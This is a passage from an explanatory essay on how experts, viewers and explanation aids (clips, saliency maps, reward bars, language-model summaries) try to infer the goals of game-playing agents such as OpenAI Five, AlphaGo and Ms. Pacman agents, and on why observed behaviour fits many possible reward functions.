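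This kind of criticism is easier to trust than a general verdict because it specifies a situation in which the agent should do badly, and anyone can recreate that situation.

### Knowing what the agent gave up

In June 2018 OpenAI reported that its heroes repeatedly abandoned their own safe lane, where a team can normally collect gold with the least danger, to take control of the opponents' safe lane. The professional commentator William "Blitz" Lee recognised this as a tactic that had become standard among professionals in the previous few years, though a newcomer might have thought the team was losing a lane. Lee said he had learned the tactic only after eight years of play, when a top team explained it to him.

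Blitz's main contribution as an expert was knowing what the heroes were giving up and what they could get for it, which made carelessness a much less likely explanation. But OpenAI drew a stronger conclusion from how its agent ranked objectives. Grouping up to attack towers takes time that heroes could spend earning gold, so the company took this ranking as further evidence that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

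The sacrifice looks smaller when measured by the published rewards. Destroying an outer tower gives each of the five heroes 2.25, or 11.25 in total, while the gold and experience from killing one creep come to about 0.4 after a small deduction. One tower is therefore worth about 28 creeps. Chan said that a hero might move to a lane for an objective that the team could take a minute or a minute and a half later. A move that a human player sees as giving up gold for the long term could thus bring a net gain in reward within two minutes. OpenAI Five may well have planned further ahead than that, but it would not have needed to in order to behave this way.

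### Lane changes and shared gold

Dotabuff also thought that human players could learn from how OpenAI Five used its lanes. People usually stay mostly in one lane. OpenAI Five's heroes began moving between lanes at about level three, ganging up on an opponent and then leaving. Berner and colleagues also list this movement among the clearest differences from human play.

Dotabuff gave an economic explanation for why OpenAI Five teleported heroes out of their lanes to kill opponents. When one of two heroes leaves a lane, the other still collects the experience there, and a kill earns more than the teleport costs. Human teams divide their heroes into cores, who receive most of the gold, and supports, who leave it for the cores. OpenAI Five sent both cores and supports on these teleports.

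Dotabuff's explanation may be a good account of why the move works, but that doesn't show that the network made the move for that reason. It is fairly safe to attribute such reasoning to human professionals, since they study the same game, discuss it in the same terms and can be asked afterwards. The network could have learned to change lanes from the kills that followed, without anything in it corresponding to the comparison Dotabuff made.

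The most detailed analysis was of how each team divided its gold. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), the richest and poorest heroes on OpenAI Five's side ended the first game just over 7,000 gold apart in total wealth, compared with over 18,000 for OG. Dotabuff wrote that the bots wanted to maximise their chances of winning and had "decided that spreading resources is the best way to do it".

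But team spirit, the setting for how far heroes shared their rewards, bears directly on who gets the gold. Suppose a hero collects 100 gold, which is worth 0.6 before sharing. Leaving aside the other adjustments to the reward, the five heroes receive the following:

| Team spirit | Hero who collects the gold | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, near the start of training | 0.456 | 0.036 |
| 1, at the end | 0.12 | 0.12 |

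In the bottom row, which hero picks up the gold doesn't affect anyone's immediate reward. Chan called 10 gold for you or for your teammate "totally interchangeable" and described the agents as "programmatically unselfish". The Game Haus noticed that supports never held back to let a core finish off an enemy, and that the kill went to whichever hero landed the last hit. A team with no preference about who gets the gold would behave like this, and its gold would end up fairly evenly spread even if nobody intended that.

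Team spirit does not force heroes to split gold evenly, because full sharing also removes any reason for a support to resist giving gold to the strongest hero. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes as it improved. Dotabuff found that the gold gap between these heroes and the supports widened during each game, though less than in human teams. So the network had probably learned something about where gold is useful. The smaller gap is also a poor guide to OpenAI Five's strategy, because it was winning the fights, and successful fights bring gold to supports as well.

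Training copies of one network under different levels of team spirit would help separate the explanations. OpenAI briefly tried something similar in an early experiment. It picked one of four levels at random for each game and gave the network that level as an input, hoping to encourage more varied play. Comparing the four levels would have shown how strongly team spirit affected the distribution of gold. OpenAI soon dropped the experiment because it did not seem to help. The 128 parameters whose removal later improved the agent's win rate were left over from it.

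Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, who played for OG in the match, also drew a lesson from how OpenAI Five distributed gold. He said in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI* that the agent had convinced him there were better ways to play than starving the supports, and that he had long believed human teams distribute gold badly. His testimony is valuable on whether the approach works, since he had just lost to it. It is weaker evidence of what the agent was aiming at, because he was already inclined to see his own theory in its play.

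JerAx described another effect of the system's reputation. When it attacked, he would think "it must know something that I don't", and then sometimes realise that the attack hadn't been so clever. Chan's early testers took an unfamiliar move for a mistake, while JerAx was inclined to take it for an insight. Both were responding to who had made the move, and we can learn little about the move's purpose from either response.

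### Fearless heroes and loyal teammates

The players who lost in August 2018 were struck by how readily the bots attacked. One player, Fogged, said that human teams walk up and wonder whether they are stronger, while the bots would "just instantly know". Another, Merlini, had not expected the bots to chase him so close to his own towers at the very start of the game. In PC Gamer's summary, the players saw an AI with no hesitation and no fear.

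OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), published later that month, gave a more mundane explanation. In those games every hero had a personal courier that opponents could not kill. The couriers delivered a constant supply of healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. A human player with the same couriers might have looked fearless too. According to OpenAI, this supply of healing led the system to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle".

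OpenAI then switched to a single courier that opponents could kill, as in the normal game, but the aggression remained. JerAx still found the bots very aggressive at times in April 2019, and Berner and colleagues describe the final agent as skilled at judging when a hero close to death should attack. Perhaps the style was good under either rule, or it may have been left over from the earlier one, since OpenAI kept training the same network after the change. OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun never had the extra couriers, so if it attacked just as relentlessly, those couriers could not be the explanation.

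Experts who avoid attributing fear to an agent often attribute some other mental state to it. Dotabuff pointed out that a human buying back and going off to kill neutral monsters is usually a sign of "tilt", the frustration that makes people play badly. It correctly didn't attribute frustration to the bots, but it then wrote that the AI "just wants to win", a claim about motive that is no better supported than frustration would have been.

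OpenAI (2019) quotes the commentator Jorien "Sheever" van der Heijden on a game she played alongside bots, one of which controlled the hero Viper. Viper died trying to help her, and she felt that "he believed in me". The network had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. If it had learned to follow allies into fights, it had learned this from allies who fought as well as it did, and it may have treated Sheever's hero as another copy. Both this explanation and loyalty predict that Viper would keep helping her after she had led it into several bad fights. Having a bot control her hero in some games, and comparing how often Viper followed, would be more informative than her impression of the rescue.

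### Move 37

Experts famously misjudged a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in March 2016, during a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players at that stage usually prefer the third and fourth lines, and the conventional view was that a stone so high gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

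Cade Metz, who covered the match for *Wired*, reported that one commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange and that the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, was also puzzled at first but then called the move beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and it won the match four games to one.

David Silver, who led the research, later checked the program's figures and found that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. The figure came from a network that had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so it doesn't measure the move's brilliance or AlphaGo's confidence in it, although people often repeat it as if it did. AlphaGo used the network's predictions to decide which moves to examine first, then searched through possible continuations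 and estimated the chance of winning from each. It chose this move because the results of the search outweighed the low prediction.

The commentators were right that the move was unconventional, which matched the program's figures. Their only error was to assume that this made it a mistake.

The figures also rule out the explanation that AlphaGo was imitating a human habit, but they don't show what the stone was for. Commentators can trace how it worked together with other stones many moves later, but a stone in the centre of the board will usually turn out to be useful for something. To show that AlphaGo played it for a particular later use, one would need to find that use in the continuations AlphaGo examined at the time, and show that the move would have scored worse without that use. AlphaGo's developers could inspect the continuations it searched, but OpenAI Five chose its actions without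 any such search.

In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected 78th move, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Several of its later moves looked bizarre to the commentators and were in fact bad. A spectator who had learned from move 37 of the second game to trust the program's strangest moves would have misread these. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well until move 87. He explained that by "thought" he meant only the output of its value network, which was around 70% at move 79. Researchers have since found ways to make much stronger Go programs blunder.

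### Putting the experts to the test

These are all anecdotes, and people remember the surprising ones. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2018) studied more systematically how experienced players assess an agent. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each side builds a base and an army while fighting on several parts of a map at once. Twenty experienced players watched a recorded game in pairs, controlling the playback and talking through what they saw. They believed that an AI was playing, but human professionals had played both sides.

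Even though they could pause the recording, the participants struggled to find the information they needed. They missed events that mattered to them and reluctantly ignored actions because following everything was too much work. This problem is more basic than bias. An expert's knowledge of the alternatives helps only at the moments the expert notices, and in a game like StarCraft or Dota several important things happen at once. Since the players being watched were human professionals, researchers could also ask them what they had been trying to do and score the observers' readings against the answers, which nobody can do with a network.

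Penney and colleagues later extended this study in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), where they also had people explain the play of a real AI. StarCraft observers tended to manage the load by focusing on what was happening rather than why. Even very experienced observers struggled to understand and judge some of the AI's unconventional behaviour. That is unfortunate, because an agent's aims are most likely to differ from a human's when its moves are unconventional.

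Experts may get better at this with practice on the right examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely from self-play. They searched its network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept the concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and that a weaker version of the network could learn from example positions and then apply to new ones.

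Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions selected to illustrate the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally they tried new positions without help. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

This is a better test than asking an expert for an opinion, because the grandmasters had to commit to a move before learning what AlphaZero would do. However, only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style rather than from learning a specific concept. The scores measure intent in the predictive sense, since the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would choose. Two grandmasters could find the same move, give different reasons for it, and both get full marks.

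## Whether clips, saliency maps and written summaries help people identify an agent's goal

Few viewers know a game well enough to interpret an agent's moves as a professional would. To help the rest, researchers have built aids such as selected clips, pictures of what the agent responds to, charts of the reward it expects and written descriptions. They often test an aid by training several agents on different rewards, showing people the aid and asking what the agent is trying to do. They usually mark answers against the training reward, so a correct answer identifies intent in the first sense, which is what the developers rewarded.

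### Picking the clips

Five clips of 20 decisions each would show only one in 200 of the decisions a hero makes in a game of Dota 2, so how well people can identify the agent's goal depends greatly on which clips they see.

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks the moments when most is at stake. It needs an action value Q(s, a) for each action the agent could take. This is the future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then plays as usual. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

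I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) describe the HIGHLIGHTS procedure in *SySLLM*. The agent plays many games while the algorithm keeps a fixed-length list of situations. When a new situation scores higher than the lowest-scoring one on the list, it takes that one's place, and its clip includes the moments just before and after. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already on the list, so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical situations.

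OpenAI Five's value function did not rate separate actions, so it would have needed extra estimates. Suppose a Dota agent has them, and its hero reaches these three moments (the numbers are invented):

| Moment | Attack the tower | Attack an enemy | Retreat | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero nearly dead, under fire | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hero healthy, tower and enemy hero both in range | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
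| Tower about to fall, only a creep nearby | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

If HIGHLIGHTS can show only one clip, it shows the hero running away. Almost any agent that benefits from staying alive would do that, so the clip doesn't help a viewer decide whether the hero wants to destroy the tower or just deal damage. The second moment would help because the two aims favour different targets there, but HIGHLIGHTS scores it lowest because this agent expects nearly the same reward from either attack.

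The rule can keep the informative clip, since an agent with a stronger preference for the tower would have a wider gap at that moment. But the score is based only on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, and doesn't account for which candidate goals the viewer is trying to tell apart.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) changed the score for one of its games to the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The game had redundant joystick directions that the agent always valued poorly, so the worst action was a bad reference point. In the example above, this version would also rank the second moment last, with a score of 0.2.

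### Marking the screen and splitting the reward

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affect the agent's output. One way to make such a map is to alter the input slightly, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this for a simple strategy game. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy or changed an object's health by 30%, and coloured the object more brightly the more the output changed.

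Participants were told that the saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it suggests that the agent is interested in objects that are bright on the map, when the map only measures how sensitive the agent's output is to each part of the image. In Pacman, a ghost could be bright because the agent is fleeing it or hunting it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that such claims often failed when tested. Saliency maps are therefore better used to form hypotheses about an agent than to support them.

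Reward bars split the agent's expectations by source. The engineers sort rewards into types, such as damage to an enemy fort or damage to a friendly one, and train a separate estimate for each type *c*. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A bar chart of the separate reward terms can show, for example, that the agent expects most of a move's benefit to come from destroying a fort. Engineers normally have to build this split into the value function before training, and OpenAI Five's value function did not have it. The chart also has bars only for the reward types the engineers chose, so it would have no bar for anything else the agent had come to pursue.

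### Four Ms. Pacman agents

The most direct test of whether such aids reveal a goal comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They used Ms. Pacman, in which the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating a large "energy pill" turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained four agents, each with its own reward:

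| Goal | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a situation from the game with an explanation of what one agent would do there, chose which of the four goals the agent had, and rated their confidence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

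| Explanation | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar episode | A video of the agent's play from a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected in the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image marking what most affected the next move | 22.5% |

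People given the best explanation still answered incorrectly almost half the time, although the correct answer was always among the four options on screen. That explanation was also the closest to watching the agent play. No comparison group watched ordinary clips, so the study doesn't show whether matching the video to the situation helped.

With the reward forecast, people did better than guessing mostly because of one agent, whose goal was to lose a life. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time, probably because only that agent's forecast showed negative rewards. They could get the answer from the minus sign without thinking about the agent's behaviour. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30%.

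When viewers of the videos misidentified an agent's goal, they mostly chose one that leads to similar play. They recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. They recognised the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, and slightly more often thought it was after pills and ghosts. Any agent crossing the maze to reach a pill also eats the dots in its path.

After watching a video of the agent trained to lose a life, viewers identified its goal correctly in 45 of roughly 100 answers. In 28 they thought it was pursuing pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. An agent that runs into a ghost and dies may be trying to die, or it may be hunting ghosts badly. Viewers who assume that an agent is trying to play well will attribute the death to a lack of skill.

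People's answers when they saw only the next move also suggest such an assumption. Each goal was correct for 100 of the 400 questions, but people chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to lose a life, though they say this needs more research. This can't be the whole explanation, because people chose pills and ghosts even less often, and that is a sensible way to play. They may have preferred the two goals that are easiest to connect with a single move.

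With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. People tended to mistake the agent that hunted ghosts for the one trying to survive, and vice versa. Towers and colleagues think the network relies on different parts of the screen for a given goal than people expect. The mix-up could also arise because the maps don't show whether the agent is chasing a highlighted ghost or fleeing it. Some of the pattern may also be due to chance, since there were about 100 answers for each agent.

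People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The two matched best for the videos, where "unconfident" answers were right 31% of the time and "very confident" answers 60%. With the next action alone, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24% of those were right.

People's overall ratings were no more reliable. On a five-point scale of how much each explanation helped them understand the goal, they gave the sentence about the next action 3.50 and the videos 3.56. The reward forecast got the lowest rating, although it had the second-highest accuracy.

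Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were only four questions per explanation, so a few slips could noticeably change the scores. The survey checked people's understanding at the start but not their attention afterwards. The agents also sometimes made moves that were poor for their own goals, so a viewer could accurately describe what an agent was doing and still get the question wrong.

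### Naming the goal and choosing the better agent

Two earlier studies found larger benefits from explanations. Septon and colleagues tested 127 people on a driving game and 159 on Ms. Pacman. Participants compared pairs of reward sources, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and judged which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent. Each participant saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

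The bars improved people's answers in both games, even though the groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pacman. Septon and colleagues suggest that the driving game may allow too little variety in behaviour for the choice of moments to matter.

Reward forecasts did poorly in the four-agent experiment, but the task there was very different. The bars were labelled with the reward sources that people had to rank, and Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. The forecasts showed only the size and timing of expected rewards, so people had to work out which goal would produce them.

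The Ms. Pacman result is also somewhat circular, because the bars displayed the same action values that Septon and colleagues had used, along with watching the agents play, to determine the right answers. They could not determine the agents' preferences from the rewards alone, because dots are so common that an agent may concentrate on them even when each is worth little.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to alter screenshots of a game in ways meant to make the agent choose a different action. For example, if an agent takes a detour but goes straight when the ghost is removed from the image, the viewer can conclude that it was avoiding the ghost. In computer tests, the altered images changed the action as intended only 46% to 59% of the time for the three Pacman agents.

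The altered images still helped participants pick out the object that mattered most to each agent. Those who saw them averaged 1.65 points out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the original scenes. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such benefit from adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS clips.

The same participants then chose which of two agents would score more points, and which would survive longer. The altered images made no significant difference in this task. Huber and colleagues point out that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to make these choices, because one also has to know which goal leads to better results in the game. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can score more than a longer-lived one because it eats blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that lives longest will score the most.

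Viewers can also underrate a good agent because of a clip that makes it look bad. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, showed 74 people summaries of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 50,000 and 55,000. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify the better of two agents. Several found the best one indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs.

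Amitai and Amir explain that such clips are poorly suited to comparing agents, because two good agents will often rate the same situations as important and make the same choice in them. Their summaries then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's alternative runs one agent and checks at each step which action the other would take. When the two disagree, each plays on from there for a few steps, and the summary shows the disagreements that led to the most different outcomes. People were much better at comparing agents when they saw these clips.

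Disagreement clips were less helpful for showing agents' goals. In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents had more of a given trait. The disagreement clips did clearly better than the HIGHLIGHTS clips in one comparison, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent trained to keep its distance from other cars all happened to show it in the right-hand lane, and the other agent was the one trained to drive there. In another comparison, the disagreement clips did slightly worse because they showed one agent on an empty stretch of road where it could drive fast. With only five clips in each summary, people can mistake the effects of chance traffic conditions for an agent's preferences.

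The studies by Septon and Huber both found aids that significantly improved people's answers about what an agent pursues. Towers and colleagues cite them as evidence that people consistently perform poorly while feeling confident, which is fair as far as the ratings go, since satisfaction did not follow performance in either study. The percentages from the three studies can't be ranked against each other because the chances of guessing correctly differ. A random guess among four goals is right a quarter of the time, while a random selection from six objects is much less likely to include the right one and no wrong ones.

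### Predicting the next move

Anderson and colleagues measured both description and prediction in 124 students with no background in AI, and the results for the two differed. In their game, a tank had to attack something in one of four parts of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

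Only the group with both aids described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The reward bars also showed, as the moves did not, that the agent expected heavy penalties for hurting friendly units, even from many attacks on enemies. It had learned its estimates while still taking random actions, some of which had hit friendly units. It still expected these penalties even though it no longer attacked friendly units unless it had no other option. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the reward bars.

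Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice a different feature of the agent's behaviour, its tendency to make suicidal attacks when its health was low. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned a change near the end had seen the maps.

The aids did not reliably help people predict the next target. Results varied between decision points, and no group improved with practice. At three points, people with both aids did worst and those with neither did best. A crude rule can work better for predicting one move than a fuller but confusing picture. At one of these three points, a participant without aids correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both aids tried to consider everything they had seen.

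Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people predict an agent's actions in different ways. They showed 147 people examples of an agent's choices and asked what it would do in new situations. One agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and another chose treatments in a simulation of HIV. In the treatment task, 78% of participants said they looked for a similar case and copied the action. Only one participant described reasoning from what a treatment was for.

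In the tile game, 20 participants described working out a goal, such as reaching blue squares, and then asking how the agent would get there. They predicted 66% of moves correctly, against 27% for the 11 who copied from similar tiles. Participants chose their own method, so those who looked for a goal may have been better at the task anyway. Many viewers never try to work out an agent's aim, which matters when prediction scores are used to measure whether they understand it.

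A predictor can even get an agent's next move right while being entirely wrong about its purpose. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, tested a language model on agents in a simulated search and rescue mission. One policy ignored both rubble and victims and moved through the rooms in a fixed north–south pattern. Given examples of its moves, the model picked up the pattern and predicted the next move roughly 60% of the time, but it never identified the reason for the move and assumed that the agent was on a rescue mission.

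In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) charted which agents completed which tasks and in what order. They report that their summaries and explanations helped people answer questions about a team's behaviour. Such a chart could show that two of OpenAI Five's heroes regularly took a tower together before moving to another lane, but a viewer would still have to infer whether taking the tower was their goal.

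### Summaries that people like

Written summaries spare viewers the work of finding patterns in clips. For the SySLLM study, Admoni and colleagues used small grid worlds, including one where an agent has to find a key and open a door. A program turned each observation and action into a sentence, and the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to summarise the record of 50 episodes. They had it write ten versions and kept one that was a moderate distance from the average, to avoid a text that was too general or too specific.

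Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched the agents and wrote their own descriptions. The model's summaries covered 81% of their points on average, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the summaries. These are good scores for describing behaviour, but they are little evidence that the model can discover a goal, because its instructions stated that the goal was to open the door.

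The published example also contains errors. According to the model's summary, the agent seemed to have a "limited perception range" and had to move closer to distant objects to detect them, although this agent could see everything in front of it. The summary also refers to 70 episodes, but the researchers had recorded 50. The students accepted 86% of the points in this summary.

Of 192 lay participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three videos, those who read the text did not do significantly better than those who watched the clips. For one agent, whose view was limited to nearby squares, readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

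That matching task is also quite different from naming an agent's goal, because two of the three agents had the same goal and differed in how far they could see. The third acted at random.

Some participants valued the written summaries because they gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the model that wrote the summaries had no access to the network that chose the agent's actions, so the reasons it presented as explanations were guesses from the record of play, as any viewer's would be.

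Zhang and colleagues found that people may not penalise an explanation for being partly made up. They copied each agent's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. To explain a move, they gave a language model the questions that led to it. For comparison, they gave the model a sample of the agent's past behaviour instead. About half of the explanations based on past behaviour contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning.

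Forty people made 1,106 choices about which of two explanations was more helpful. They preferred the explanations from the decision tree, so quality mattered to them. But explanations containing made-up information did about as well against the decision-tree explanations as those without it. Participants had some way to check the explanations, because they could see what the agent did next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people either didn't notice the made-up information or didn't find the explanations less helpful because of it.

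### Goals that viewers supply

Most of these studies give people a list of possible goals, but Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, looked at what people infer without one. Nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice, and said aloud what they thought was happening. They readily attributed goals, knowledge and deliberate strategies to the agent. One said it had "memorized" which tiles to avoid.

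Some viewers thought the agent's goal was to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. This is understandable, because an agent that falls through the ice never reaches the exit.

The researchers accept that their study encouraged human comparisons, because they had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the agent on the screen looked like a person. They then surveyed 34 people about robots, using more neutral wording. Participants again described detailed aims, such as placing a box of medicine safely within a patient's reach. However, the survey asked directly what goals the robot had, so it can't show that people would have thought of goals unprompted. A few answered that the robot had none.

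Viewers may also infer a goal that depends on a feature the agent cannot use. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent in the tile game moved only according to the colours of the tiles, but some still concluded that it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. Similarly, a spectator who sees the whole map in a clip of Dota 2 could conclude that a hero is trying to reach the middle when it is responding to something nearby.

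In the rescue mission, both people and the language model tended to expect an agent to clear rubble or help a victim as soon as it found either, but some agents explored every room first. In situations where either strategy would produce the same move, the language model recognised the explorers' strategy in 0 of 20 cases without the decision tree and 18 of 20 with it.

Ten people also asked the language model follow-up questions about an agent's behaviour. They found this useful mainly when the agent explored first and so did not act as they expected. The model answered from the decision tree, a simplified copy of the policy, so its answers could reflect the agent's reasons only to the extent that the copy had captured them.

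## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

If two viewers name different goals for the same agent, both goals may fit every move it made. Even a complete record of an agent's choices fits many goals, so better clips would not show which one the agent has.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of using a reward function to produce behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) saw two uses for it: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They assumed the behaviour was optimal and worked out the full set of reward functions under which it would be optimal.

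That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, every policy gets the same total, so every policy is optimal, whether the hero destroys the enemy's ancient or walks in circles. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls solutions like this "just silly". Ng and Russell avoided them by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most. This gives a single answer, but it is the researcher who chooses to prefer a wide margin, and the behaviour doesn't show that the agent's real reward has one.

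### A reward for walking the wrong way

Plausible rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of three cells can step left or right. Reaching the right-hand cell, the exit, gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Other moves give no reward, and an agent that steps left from the left-hand cell hits a wall and stays where it is. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay (γ = 0.9).

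Now give each cell a number Φ, its potential: 10 for the left cell, 4 for the middle and 0 for the exit. For every move from a cell *s* to a cell *s′*, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward:

| Move | Old reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Left cell into the wall | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Middle to left cell | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
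| Middle to exit | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |

The new reward pays 5 for walking away from the exit and charges 3 for reaching it. One might expect an agent trained on it to stay at the far end. These are the totals for three plans that start in the middle cell:

| Plan | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the exit | 1 | −3 |
| Step left, then go to the exit | 0.81 | 5 − 5.76 − 2.43 = −3.19 |
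| Step left and stay there for ever | 0 | 5 − 9 = −4 |

Going straight to the exit is still the best plan, because every total has fallen by exactly 4, the potential of the starting cell, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An agent gains a cell's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so over a whole game everything cancels except the potential of the first cell. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, in a game without discounting, the additions around any closed loop must sum to zero so that the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

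Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that additions of this form always preserve the best policy. Rescaling the reward does too, but any other change can make a different policy best without further assumptions about the environment. They meant this as advice for designers of shaped rewards. OpenAI Five's shaped reward does not follow it, because the rewards heroes receive for gold and towers are never subtracted, even at the end of the game. It could therefore favour a different policy from the one that wins most often.

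An observer who sees the agent walk straight to the exit cannot tell whether the reward for exiting is 1 or −3. This ambiguity does not make predictions worse, because the cancellation does not depend on how the cells connect. An optimal agent would act the same under both rewards in a corridor with a different layout.

Other ambiguities do matter for prediction. "Reach the exit" and "get as far right as possible" also lead to the same moves in this corridor, but they lead to different moves if someone puts the exit at the left-hand end. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this problem. A set of rewards can all fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, yet they may lead to different policies in a new one.

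Watching the agent in more environments narrows the set of goals that fit its behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier work by Amin and Singh implies that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must be able to see everything and design the environments, and the agent must maximise its goal perfectly in each new one. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions. OpenAI Five did not maximise its goal perfectly, since its heroes could get stuck behind a wall of rock.

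### Goals and mistakes

When an agent makes mistakes, an observer has to infer how it chooses actions as well as what its goal is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its systematic errors. The observer sees only the policy π, and every pair with p(R) = π fits it equally well. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown.

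The usual account of OpenAI Five's match against OG is that it was trying to win and played well. Reverse both halves, and it was trying to lose and chose its moves so badly that it won. Both accounts predict the same moves. In fact some planner will fit any reward whatever, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed policy regardless. These pairs all fit:

| Reward | Planner |
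|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Makes the observed moves whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move the agent in fact makes, 0 for any other | Takes whatever pays most right now |
| −1 for each move the agent in fact makes, 0 for any other | Takes whatever pays least right now |
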